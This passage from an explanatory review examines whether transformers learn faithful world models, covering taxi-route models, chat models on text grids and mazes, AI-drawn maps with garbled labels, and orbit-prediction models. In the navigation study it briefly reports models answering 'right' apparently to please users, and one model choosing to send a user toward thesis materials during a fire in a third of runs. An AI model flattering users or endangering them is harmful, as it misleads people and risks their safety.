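The researchers also tested whether the models could recover from detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. They allowed only detours from which the taxi could still reach its destination within the 100-step limit. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Model | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
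|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In a harsher version, the software chose the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With a 75 per cent chance of such a detour at each turn, the random-walk model completed 51 per cent of routes and the other two models completed none.

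The 1 per cent column shows how fragile the shortest-path model is. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so about a third of rides of that length would have at least one turn replaced (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). The model failed on 31 per cent of rides, which suggests that one replaced turn was usually enough to ruin a route. This is a clear case of distribution shift, because the model trained only on shortest paths and a wrong turn forces it to continue a kind of route that was not in its training data. The random-walk model trained on millions of routes full of pointless turns, so a few more make little difference.

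In the published experiment, each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a forced detour, and the random-walk model still completed 99 per cent of its routes. Press coverage got this result wrong. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Keyon Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67, but the experiment closed no streets. MIT also reported that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model coped well even when half its turns could be replaced.

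Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* repeated the claim about closed streets and wrongly gave the impression that large language models like GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had provided the driving directions. Vafa and colleagues did not test Claude, and they tested GPT-4 and seven other language models only on seating puzzles. In these puzzles, statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning that in most trials it accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after an equivalent set. This is evidence that GPT-4 reasons inconsistently.

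### A faithful map inside the random-walk model

In a September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the conclusion that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map. They argue that a wrong route can come from a bad map or from the model mistaking its position on a good map, and that a reconstruction from the model's output cannot distinguish the two. They therefore examined the model's internal activations.

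After each turn, the model represents the ride as a list of 1,600 numbers, which its 48 layers update one after another. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the lists from many rides passing through it and subtracted the average for all intersections. The result is a direction in that space, which they call the intersection's feature. On new rides, they identified the current intersection by finding the feature that best matched the model's list. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

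The model might not use information that researchers can read from it, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the activations. They chose rides in which the taxi was one turn from its goal, subtracted the feature of the taxi's true intersection, and added the feature of another intersection from which a different turn led to the goal. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then predicted the correct turn for the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used features of random intersections.

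To test whether the model had also learned the streets, the researchers trained a probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict which intersection a turn in that direction would lead to. They left a quarter of the intersections out of the training so that the probes could not succeed by memorising the answers. At these intersections, the probes picked the right neighbour out of 4,516 candidates 89 per cent of the time.

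The model chooses among legal turns with a separate mechanism that Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns remained legal, but the share of 18- to 32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

### Superposition and four kinds of illegal turn

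If the map is good, something else must cause the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues blame superposition, the storage of many features as overlapping directions in the same space. On a flat sheet of paper, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but dozens fit if they can point in similar directions. A signal along one arrow then also registers partly on its neighbours. The features of 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

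This overlap is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is probably legal anyway. Its record of recent positions also helps it find the right intersection again. On difficult rides, the wrong feature was strongest at about 1.5 per cent of steps, and the model recovered within five moves in about two-thirds of these cases.

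To find out when the model does not recover, the researchers ran a stress test on new rides like those used to reconstruct the map. A typical ride started 32 moves from its destination, compared with 9 in the training data. The model reached the destination on 81 per cent of rides, made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent, and stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves on the rest. More than half of the illegal turns occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up only 0.1 per cent of those in rides like the training data. In these situations, the signal for the taxi's true position is unusually weak and the noise from other features is high.

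Beckmann and colleagues sort the illegal turns into four main types:

- Fatal slips (25 per cent): the feature of a wrong intersection becomes the strongest, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but is illegal at the true position.
- Silent slips (24 per cent): the correct feature is still the strongest, but weaker signals from wrong intersections make an illegal turn more likely.
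- Full corruption (29 per cent): the position signal is so weak that the strongest feature has almost nothing in common with the correct one.
- Give-up slips (16 per cent): late in a ride and far from the goal, a pattern that promotes stopping becomes active while the position signal is especially noisy.

In most of the remaining 6 per cent, the model gave illegal turns a total probability below 0.1 per cent, and the sampling software picked one by chance.

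The researchers tested this explanation by changing the position signal. When they weakened the signal and added noise in rides that had been going well, the model began to make illegal turns. When they removed the noise just before an illegal turn, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Adding the feature of the true intersection after every turn raised the share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With a 75 per cent chance of the harsher kind of detour, it raised the completion rate from 63 to 72 per cent. The 63 per cent comes from a larger sample than the 51 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported. Position errors therefore explain many of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

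### What the reply changes

The reply casts most doubt on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the model's position at the end of both routes was still almost always correct. For this model, a low compression score seems mainly to reflect trouble on the long journey that follows, rather than a failure to represent two routes as ending in the same place.

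The two groups also mean different things by a map. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the true map by behaviour, as the ability to generate every legal route and no illegal one. The model that made illegal turns on 8.5 per cent of rides doesn't meet this definition, whatever its internal structure. Beckmann and colleagues look for an internal structure that matches the city and influences the model's turns. Their evidence suggests that the random-walk model has such a structure, though the model still can't use it reliably on long trips.

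The reply does not fix the model's behaviour, which is what matters to a passenger. Under the harsher detours, the unedited model made an illegal turn on 26 per cent of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 11 per cent. The researchers could strengthen the position signal only because they already knew the taxi's true position. Anyone with that information and a street map could use an ordinary route-finding program instead.

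The main analysis covers only one model, and a briefer comparison gives much less reason to revise the verdict on the other two. Beckmann and colleagues found these results when they applied their measurements to all three:

| Model | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Correct next intersection from street probe | Stress-test rides without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
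| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

Both shortest-path models have a working goal compass, so they can head in roughly the right direction, but the researchers found little sign of an accurate street map in either. Their search method may partly explain this. In a separate check on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the averaged features. But edits based on the probe redirected the model less often than edits based on the averages, so the model may make little use of the information the probe finds.

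The difference between the models probably comes from the variety of their training routes. They have the same design and size, and the noisy-shortest-path model processed more text during training (about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model), yet its map is far worse.

Longer training also seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With a 75 per cent chance of a random detour at each turn, their ordinary next-token model completed 85 per cent of routes, compared with 74 per cent in the original experiment. A second model, also trained to predict its own next internal state, completed 95 per cent. The extra training task helped much less when Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models with the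 harsher detours. The ordinary model then completed 77.5 per cent of routes and the second model 78.5 per cent. Both results are well above the original random-walk model's 63 per cent, even though the original model is larger.

A different training method has brought much smaller improvements to models that see only shortest paths. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models that learn to predict up to eight turns ahead. The best of them raised compression precision from 0.11 to 0.14, and when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, the share of valid routes rose only from 69 to 73 per cent.

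## Chat models asked to draw and use maps

The taxi model learned one city from millions of routes, but a chat model more often has to work with an unfamiliar map that the user types or uploads. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave chat models six navigation tasks and ran each model 100 times per task, mainly to study the failures that a high success rate can hide. Two tasks use maps typed as text, two use sequences of photographs, and two use descriptions in words.

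### Routes on a text grid

In the typed maps, S marks the start, G the goal, # an obstacle and a full stop free ground. The model has to draw a safe route in asterisks and list its coordinates. Here is a small map of this kind with a correct answer:

```
Map           Answer
S . # . .     S * # . .
. . # . #     . * # . #
# . . . .     # * * * *
. # # . G     . # # . G
```

Counting rows and columns from zero, the coordinates are (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) and (3,4). An answer succeeds only if it meets all five criteria:

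- The route leads from S to G.
- It crosses no obstacle.
- The map keeps its original size, symbols and spacing.
- Every step goes up, down, left or right, never diagonally.
- The drawn route matches the list of coordinates, in the same order.

The route need not be the shortest. Han and colleagues used an easy, a normal and a hard map, plus two maps, called Map 1 and Map 2, in which question marks stand for unknown cells. The route can avoid these cells on Map 1 but not on Map 2. The example above would resemble Map 2 if the middle cell of its third row were a question mark. On Map 2, a model can answer correctly either by assuming that unknown cells are passable and drawing a route through one, or by assuming that they are blocked and replying that no path exists.

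These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Unknown cells, Map 1 | Unknown cells, Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 93 | 73 | 90 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the easy map but failed every time on harder maps, often with routes that stopped halfway. Llama-3-8b, a much smaller model, could not even copy the map. Its rows collapsed, and it marked the path with question marks. A model also scores zero if it finds a good route but drops a row when copying the map, so the table doesn't measure route planning alone.

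The 100 runs repeat the same map, which probably explains some of the sudden drops and may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the normal map than on the easy one. The paper's confidence interval for 100 successes in 100 runs is 96 to 100 per cent, but this range applies to further attempts at that map and is of little use for predicting performance on new ones.

On Map 1, GPT-5 assumed in every run that unknown cells were blocked. On Map 2, where that assumption rules out every route, it replied that no path exists in only 27 per cent of runs. Most of its other correct answers must therefore have gone through an unknown cell. Both replies count as correct, but a robot's owner would want to know that GPT-5 tends to drop the cautious assumption when it rules out reaching the goal. Some of the failures involved forbidden diagonal steps. Han and colleagues give their number as both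 "two" and 7 per cent, so it isn't clear whether these steps explain two of the seven failures or all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Map 2 is also inconsistent, at 56 per cent in the table and 57 in the text.

### Photographs, directions and a fire

For the image tasks, the researchers took five frames from each of 100 short journeys, half of them indoors. In one task, the model is given the frames in order and must say which way the camera turns. In the other, one frame is missing and the model must pick it from two candidates. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on either task. GPT-5 scored 64 per cent on turns and 92 per cent on missing frames. The other eleven models scored between 37 and 53 per cent on turns, largely because they kept answering "right". Han and colleagues suggest that this is because "right" also means "correct" and models tend to give answers that please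 the user. They did not test this explanation, but a simple check would be to ask in a language that has different words for the two meanings.

On missing frames, the other models scored between 10 and 68 per cent. The researchers describe most of these results as close to random, but 10 per cent is much worse than random. Some models refused to answer or chose an option that did not exist, such as a third image, which may partly explain scores below random.

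In the orientation task, which has no pictures, a character starts facing north and follows a list of turns, and the model says which way the character ends up facing. GPT-5 scored 98 per cent on the easy version, 82 on the normal one and 100 on the hard one. The paper gives the 98 per cent score a confidence interval of 82.38 to 95.10, which does not include 98 and belongs to a score of 90. The same mistake appears beside Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 98. The correct interval, 92.96 to 99.76, appears elsewhere in the same table.

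In the evacuation task, a building is on fire and the model chooses among four directions. All five models in the table above always chose the exit in the easy version. The hard version adds that the user's important thesis materials are elsewhere in the building. In this version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time, while GPT-4o did so in 98 per cent of runs and Llama-3-8b in 46 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit in 67 per cent of runs, the professor's office that held the materials in 32 per cent, and a server room in 1 per cent. The server room appears only in the answer options, not in the story.

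A system that sends people to retrieve documents during a fire one time in three is unfit to direct an evacuation. The result is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that newer models are not always safer, because it comes from one prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat its predecessor on most of the other tests. Han and colleagues speculate that later training eroded earlier safety behaviour, but they had no way to examine that training. They also call the drop from 100 to 67 per cent "40% worse", although the score fell by a third. They write that GPT-4o refused to respond to safety-critical prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its 98 per cent result.

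### Newer models and harder mazes

All of these chat models have since been superseded. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested several of their successors on pictures of mazes. The main set has 100 mazes, up to 13 squares wide, and some have no solution. The model must state whether a route exists, give the length of the shortest one and list its exact moves, without using other software. GPT-5.5 solved 96, GPT-5.4 91, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 and Claude Opus 4.7 31. GPT-5.5's result is better evidence of performance on new maps than GPT-5's perfect score on three, because it covers many different mazes.

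The scores depend heavily on how much the model is allowed to write before answering. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes. Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models first copy the picture into a grid of text and then try one path after another in words. Claude's visible reasoning shows this clearly, while the evidence for GPT-5.5 is more indirect. Claude's errors came mostly from the copying. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described an empty 5-by-5 maze as 7 by 7. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct text grid instead of the picture, it solved 90 mazes.

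Rodríguez Salgado contrasts this laborious search with people, who supposedly trace such mazes at a glance, but the experiment did not time any people. A user who only needs a correct route may not care how the model found it, but the method matters more on large mazes. GPT-5.5 got four of ten 20-by-20 mazes right, but three of those four had no solution, so it found a route in only one of the seven solvable mazes. Rodríguez Salgado blames the failures on the answer-length limit, but that limit cut off only two of the six. In three others the model gave the right length but a wrong path, and in one it declared a solvable maze impossible, so a higher limit might not have fixed those four.

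How well a model finds routes can depend on the format in which it receives the map. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave models the same mazes either as a list of connected squares or as a character grid. On mazes of 5 by 5 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent from the list and 34 per cent from the grid. The mazes contain loops and only an exact match with the reference path counted, so some good routes may have been marked wrong, but that would affect both formats and hardly explains so large a gap. A model that turned either description into the same internal map should do about equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on Han and colleagues' grids may therefore be due to the format of the map as well as to the model's planning.

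### Maps drawn as pictures

Chat products can also draw maps. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the technology site The Register soon asked it for a map of the United States with each state named. *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that the states had the right shapes but only Montana and Kansas had the right names. Oregon was "Onegon", Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia". The blog repeated the request the next morning and got a somewhat better map, with Florida labelled "FEORDA". GPT-5 gave a perfect answer when the blog asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas.

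The model therefore had the facts but failed to reproduce them in the drawing. A language model writes "Oregon" using ready-made tokens, while an image generator has to form each letter out of shapes. "Onegon" differs from "Oregon" by only a few strokes in the whole picture, so training for overall resemblance probably does little to correct the error. Gregory Kusnick, a reader of the blog, proposed much the same explanation, that the software treats the names as pixels that should look like map text.

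Asking again did not solve the problem. GPT-5 also drew a timeline of American presidents for the blog Language Log that contained fictional names. It identified the fictional names in its written reply, but then produced more wrong versions. Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025) describes another exchange, in which GPT-5 suggested laying clean text over a finished picture. When the blog accepted, the first result misspelled Shakespeare's name as "SMAKESPEARE" in crediting a book to him.

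A map also has many chances to go wrong. Suppose a generator gets each label right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A map of 50 states would then be free of errors only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This is why an image can be nearly right and still fail an exam. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GenExam*, set image models 1,000 drawing questions in ten subjects. GPT-5 graded each picture against a reference image and a list of specific points. Under the strict rule, a picture passes only if every point is correct and the spelling, logic and legibility are almost perfect. Under the relaxed rule, it earns partial credit. The geography scores were:

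| Image model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 15.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.6 | 92.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.8 | 96.5 |

Progress was fast, but even Google's Nano Banana Pro failed about a quarter of the geography questions. Geography questions are only a rough measure of how well a model handles maps, and another AI model graded the results.

### Better spelling and misplaced countries

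In April 2026, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 claimed much better world knowledge and dense text, and described a mode that can search the web before drawing. In September, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) praised a joke diagram of a cat whose eyes were labelled "gaze of judgment", but neither of these examples tests maps.

At an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa that named six countries, including Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique. Hansler (2026), reporting for CNN, found that none of the lines from the names led to the right place. Semafor noted that the map showed Nigeria as landlocked. Reuters found a watermark from OpenAI's tools in the image, but the reports do not establish which model drew it. Readers of Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) noticed that the coloured areas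 matched no country, and one suggested that they were river basins. In that case, no arrangement of the labels could have been correct. The department called the map "an unfortunate error".

A larger study, *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps* (Sobczak and Gołębiowska, 2026), found a similar split between appearance and content in 704 maps from eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The researchers requested maps of temperature, population density, natural regions and political divisions, at scales from the whole world down to districts. Titles, style and layout scored highest, while place names, borders and the mapped data scored lowest, so a neat map may still be inaccurate. The choice of tool affected the scores most, but the researchers do not name the versions, so some of the maps may come from older models.

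Sobczak and Gołębiowska suggest connecting the tools to authoritative geographic data. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026) describes one such system, MapGPT, in which a language model uses mapping tools to draw maps from structured data instead of generating pixels. If the software reads Oregon's border and name from a file, it doesn't have to generate the label, which avoids misspellings like "Onegon". The language model can still choose the wrong file or plot the wrong column, but a person can check those choices without inspecting every letter on the map.

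## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits allow a stricter version of the taxi experiment because one short formula governs all the data. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = G·m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. The same law explains tides and the flight of a cannonball. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained only to predict positions also learns Newton's law.

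### Ten million simulated solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They varied the masses and orbits at random, based the orbits' shapes on those of known planets around other stars, and ignored the planets' slight pull on one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart for half of the systems and six months apart for the rest.

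To turn positions into tokens, software divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 equal bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next token.

The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When the model ran on its own output for 100 steps, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

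### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the examples. Suppose two students continue the series 1, 2, 4. One doubles each number and writes 8. The other adds 1, then 2, then 3, and writes 7. Both rules fit the examples, and only the continuation shows which one each student used. The inductive bias probe gives a trained model many small new tasks and examines how the model extrapolates.

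In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of a star and its planet determine how they will move. Together these quantities form the state. The probe uses the state as follows:

1. The researchers invent a quantity that is a simple weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. They train a copy of the orbit model on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. The copy predicts the quantity for orbits outside those examples.
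4. The researchers repeat this for 100 invented quantities and compare the predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

A hundred examples may leave several reasonable ways to extrapolate, so the probe measures which orbits the model treats alike, not how accurate its predictions are. If the model relied on the state, two orbits in nearly the same state would get nearly the same prediction in task after task, as they do from the oracle. The transformer often gave such orbits different predictions, and it gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states. The compression test on the taxi models also checked whether a model treats equivalent situations alike, but without first teaching the model anything new.

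The oracle may have an unfair advantage because it is given the planet's mass. The transformer cannot work out the mass from the positions, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues also ran an easier version, in which they trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and supplied two labelled points from every orbit in the test. The results were still poor.

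### Five galaxies and five formulas

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions. They had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The model only had to point each force at the Sun and reduce it with the square of the distance. Both follow from the positions in its input, but the predicted forces were poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar states among its labelled examples did well, so the task was feasible with very few labels.

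For a larger test, the researchers used the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression to the model's predictions. This is a search by software through formulas built from m₁, m₂, r and ordinary mathematical operations, for one that reproduces a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law every time, and the transformer's led to a different formula for each galaxy. Here are two of the five, with the formula from the easier two-body version:

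| Source of the predicted forces | Recovered formula |
|---|---|
| Oracle given the true state, every galaxy | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Transformer, galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Transformer, galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer trained on two-body systems | F ∝ m₁/eʳ |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not include distance. In the formula for galaxy 4, the force repeatedly rises and falls as the planet moves away. In the two-body formula, the force weakens with distance, but exponentially, and the formula leaves out one of the masses.

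Symbolic regression returns some formula even for numbers that follow no law, and that alone can make the formula change from sample to sample. The results are therefore good evidence that the predictions do not follow the inverse-square law, but much weaker evidence that the model contains five other laws. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the model extrapolates "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

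### What the models may rely on instead

Two simpler experiments in the same paper suggest that a model can learn which moves are legal without learning the true state. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, including transformers, on moves along a line with two to five positions and on games of Othello. The networks almost always predicted legal moves. They also did well on the inductive bias probe for the shortest lines, but their scores fell as the line got longer and were worse still on Othello. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares the line to a row of lily pads on which a frog jumps left, jumps right or stays put. The article says the networks failed once the number of dimensions increased, but the experiment only added positions to a single line.

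The researchers then trained an Othello model to reconstruct the whole board from the list of moves. The model often misplaced pieces, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. On the probe's new tasks, the networks were also more likely to give matching answers for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. As in the Connect-4 example, a network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

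The networks trained on Othello games still learned new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more pieces, better than networks that started from scratch. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on these tasks, although a comparison of only five networks is weak evidence.

### Chat models and disguised data

Chat models are harder to test for discovery because their training text includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran an experiment similar to their force test on large language models, but such an experiment can show only whether a model applies a law already in its training text.

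Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, tried to avoid this problem by disguising the data. He simulated an Earth-like and a Mars-like planet for 30 years, recorded the directions of the star and the second planet as seen from the first, and gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 unlabelled observations. He told it that they came from a "nanocircuit" with a simple, almost geometrical rule. After 67 minutes, the model had found the main periods and considered a sum of two circles, which amounts to both planets circling the star, but it had not found the ellipses. This was one informal trial, and Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard by not saying that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

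### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model had failed because of its design. They identified three causes and proposed a remedy for each.

The first is the division of space into tokens. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, here 768, which start out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but at first their lists are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

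Liu and colleagues tested how well the released orbit model had learned this by searching the token lists for a direction along which the bins line up in their true order. The best direction gave an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the token lists represent it, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a model with such a poor map of space cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

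To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins therefore divides the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. This formula comes from tests with 64 to 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, extra data brought diminishing returns, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more. But wider bins make predictions less precise. If 128 bins covered the original 100 AU, each would be almost 0.8 AU wide, more than the gap between the orbits of Earth and Mars.

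The poor token map may not be the whole explanation. It describes only how positions enter the network, and the model predicted orbits so accurately that its later layers almost certainly recovered the positions in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might store the map in a way their search for a straight line would miss.

### Noise to keep the planet in orbit

The other way to preserve the map is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to accumulating errors. The predicted planet strays further off course at each step and soon falls into the sun or flies off into space. Tokens limit this drift by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

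The second remedy is to add random noise to the positions in the model's input during training while keeping the target exact. For a trajectory with positions rᵢ, training minimises the sum over all steps of

‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the model, each ε is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The model learns to predict the correct next position even when its record of the past is slightly wrong, as it will be when the model runs on its own output. The noise must be strong enough to stop the drift but weak enough not to hide the orbit, and the best setting was around σ = 0.1 for orbits with average radii between 0.5 and 2 units. With the noise tuned this way, models that used continuous coordinates predicted better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data. Without it, they could fall behind when the data set was large.

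### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

Even with both remedies, the model learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found that this depended on the context length, the number of past positions the model can use.

Newton's law needs very few of them. If Δt is the time between observations and M is the mass of the star, the next position is approximately

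r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² · GM · r(t)/‖r(t)‖³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. With a context of two positions, a model can easily calculate the straight-line part, but it needs something equivalent to the gravitational force to get the bend right. With a context of 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. The ellipse stays the same throughout the orbit, and errors in individual positions tend to cancel out, so this method is more reliable when the model has a long record.

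To see which method the models used, the researchers trained linear probes to read two sets of quantities from the internal activations. One set described the force and the other the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. These were the approximate R² values:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew through intermediate lengths, the ellipse became steadily easier to read from the models and the force harder to read. The models with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Choosing among these models by prediction error alone would therefore favor one that fits ellipses.

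### Whether the remedies amount to discovery

A model that fits curves and a model that uses Newton's law can make almost the same predictions for ordinary orbits. Their predictions should differ in new situations, such as a planet with two stars, where the law still applies but a single ellipse no longer describes the path. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to perform better in radically new cases, but they present this as speculation.

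Their evidence is also of a different kind from the original study's. A probe alone, as in the taxi experiment, cannot show that the model uses the force to predict positions, or that it could apply the law to a new task. Vafa and colleagues gave this as a reason to test behaviour, because several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations. The force is particularly easy to represent in the Stanford data, since every star has the same mass and the force depends only on the planet's position.

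The short context also depends on the constant mass. In the original data, the stars had different masses. A heavier star bends the path more, so two positions do not determine the third, and the model would need at least one more position to estimate the star's mass. The third remedy therefore could not be applied unchanged to the model it was meant to explain.

Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because Newton's law is a second-order equation, so the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next. They describe the preference for recent information as a minimal and general assumption, and it is much weaker than writing the law into the network. Still, researchers studying an unknown system would not know the right length in advance, and going by the prediction errors in this experiment, they would have chosen a longer one. Vafa and colleagues mention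 an earlier network that did recover the gravitational law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

The failure is not necessarily a fixed limit of transformers. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking only whether such models had yet got from good predictions to a world model, not whether they could. The Stanford results show that fairly modest design changes can alter what a transformer represents. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

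### Adding physics to the training

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but changed the training task. Their transformer learned to predict the next position and also to estimate physical quantities from its internal activations, including angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the predicted orbits, even though the model does not use the extra estimate when it generates positions. In some versions, training the model to predict how its own representation of a planet changes over time also helped it learn forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. These gains suggest that the tokens and the long context are less of an obstacle than the Stanford account implies, although the labels for angular momentum again came from people who knew the physics.

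The same researchers improved predictions more by putting mechanics into the step that generates the motion. They gave two models a pair of images of a swinging pendulum and had them predict the next 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The first model repeatedly predicted visual features and converted them into angles. The second estimated the pendulum's angle and speed once, then calculated its later motion using equations of motion with learned forces. The second model reduced the typical angle error from about 50 degrees to 13, and from about 65 degrees to 3 for a pendulum slowed by friction. Christou and colleagues caution that a model can get better at estimating a physical quantity without getting better at long forecasts.

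Conserved quantities can also expose errors that a comparison of positions over a few steps would miss. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) examined simulated projectiles, pendulums and masses on springs, whose energy should stay constant. In trajectories generated by diffusion models, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. The ratios are so large partly because the energy in the true trajectories hardly varies, so they do not mean the generated motion looked thousands of times worse.

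## Video generators that break physical laws

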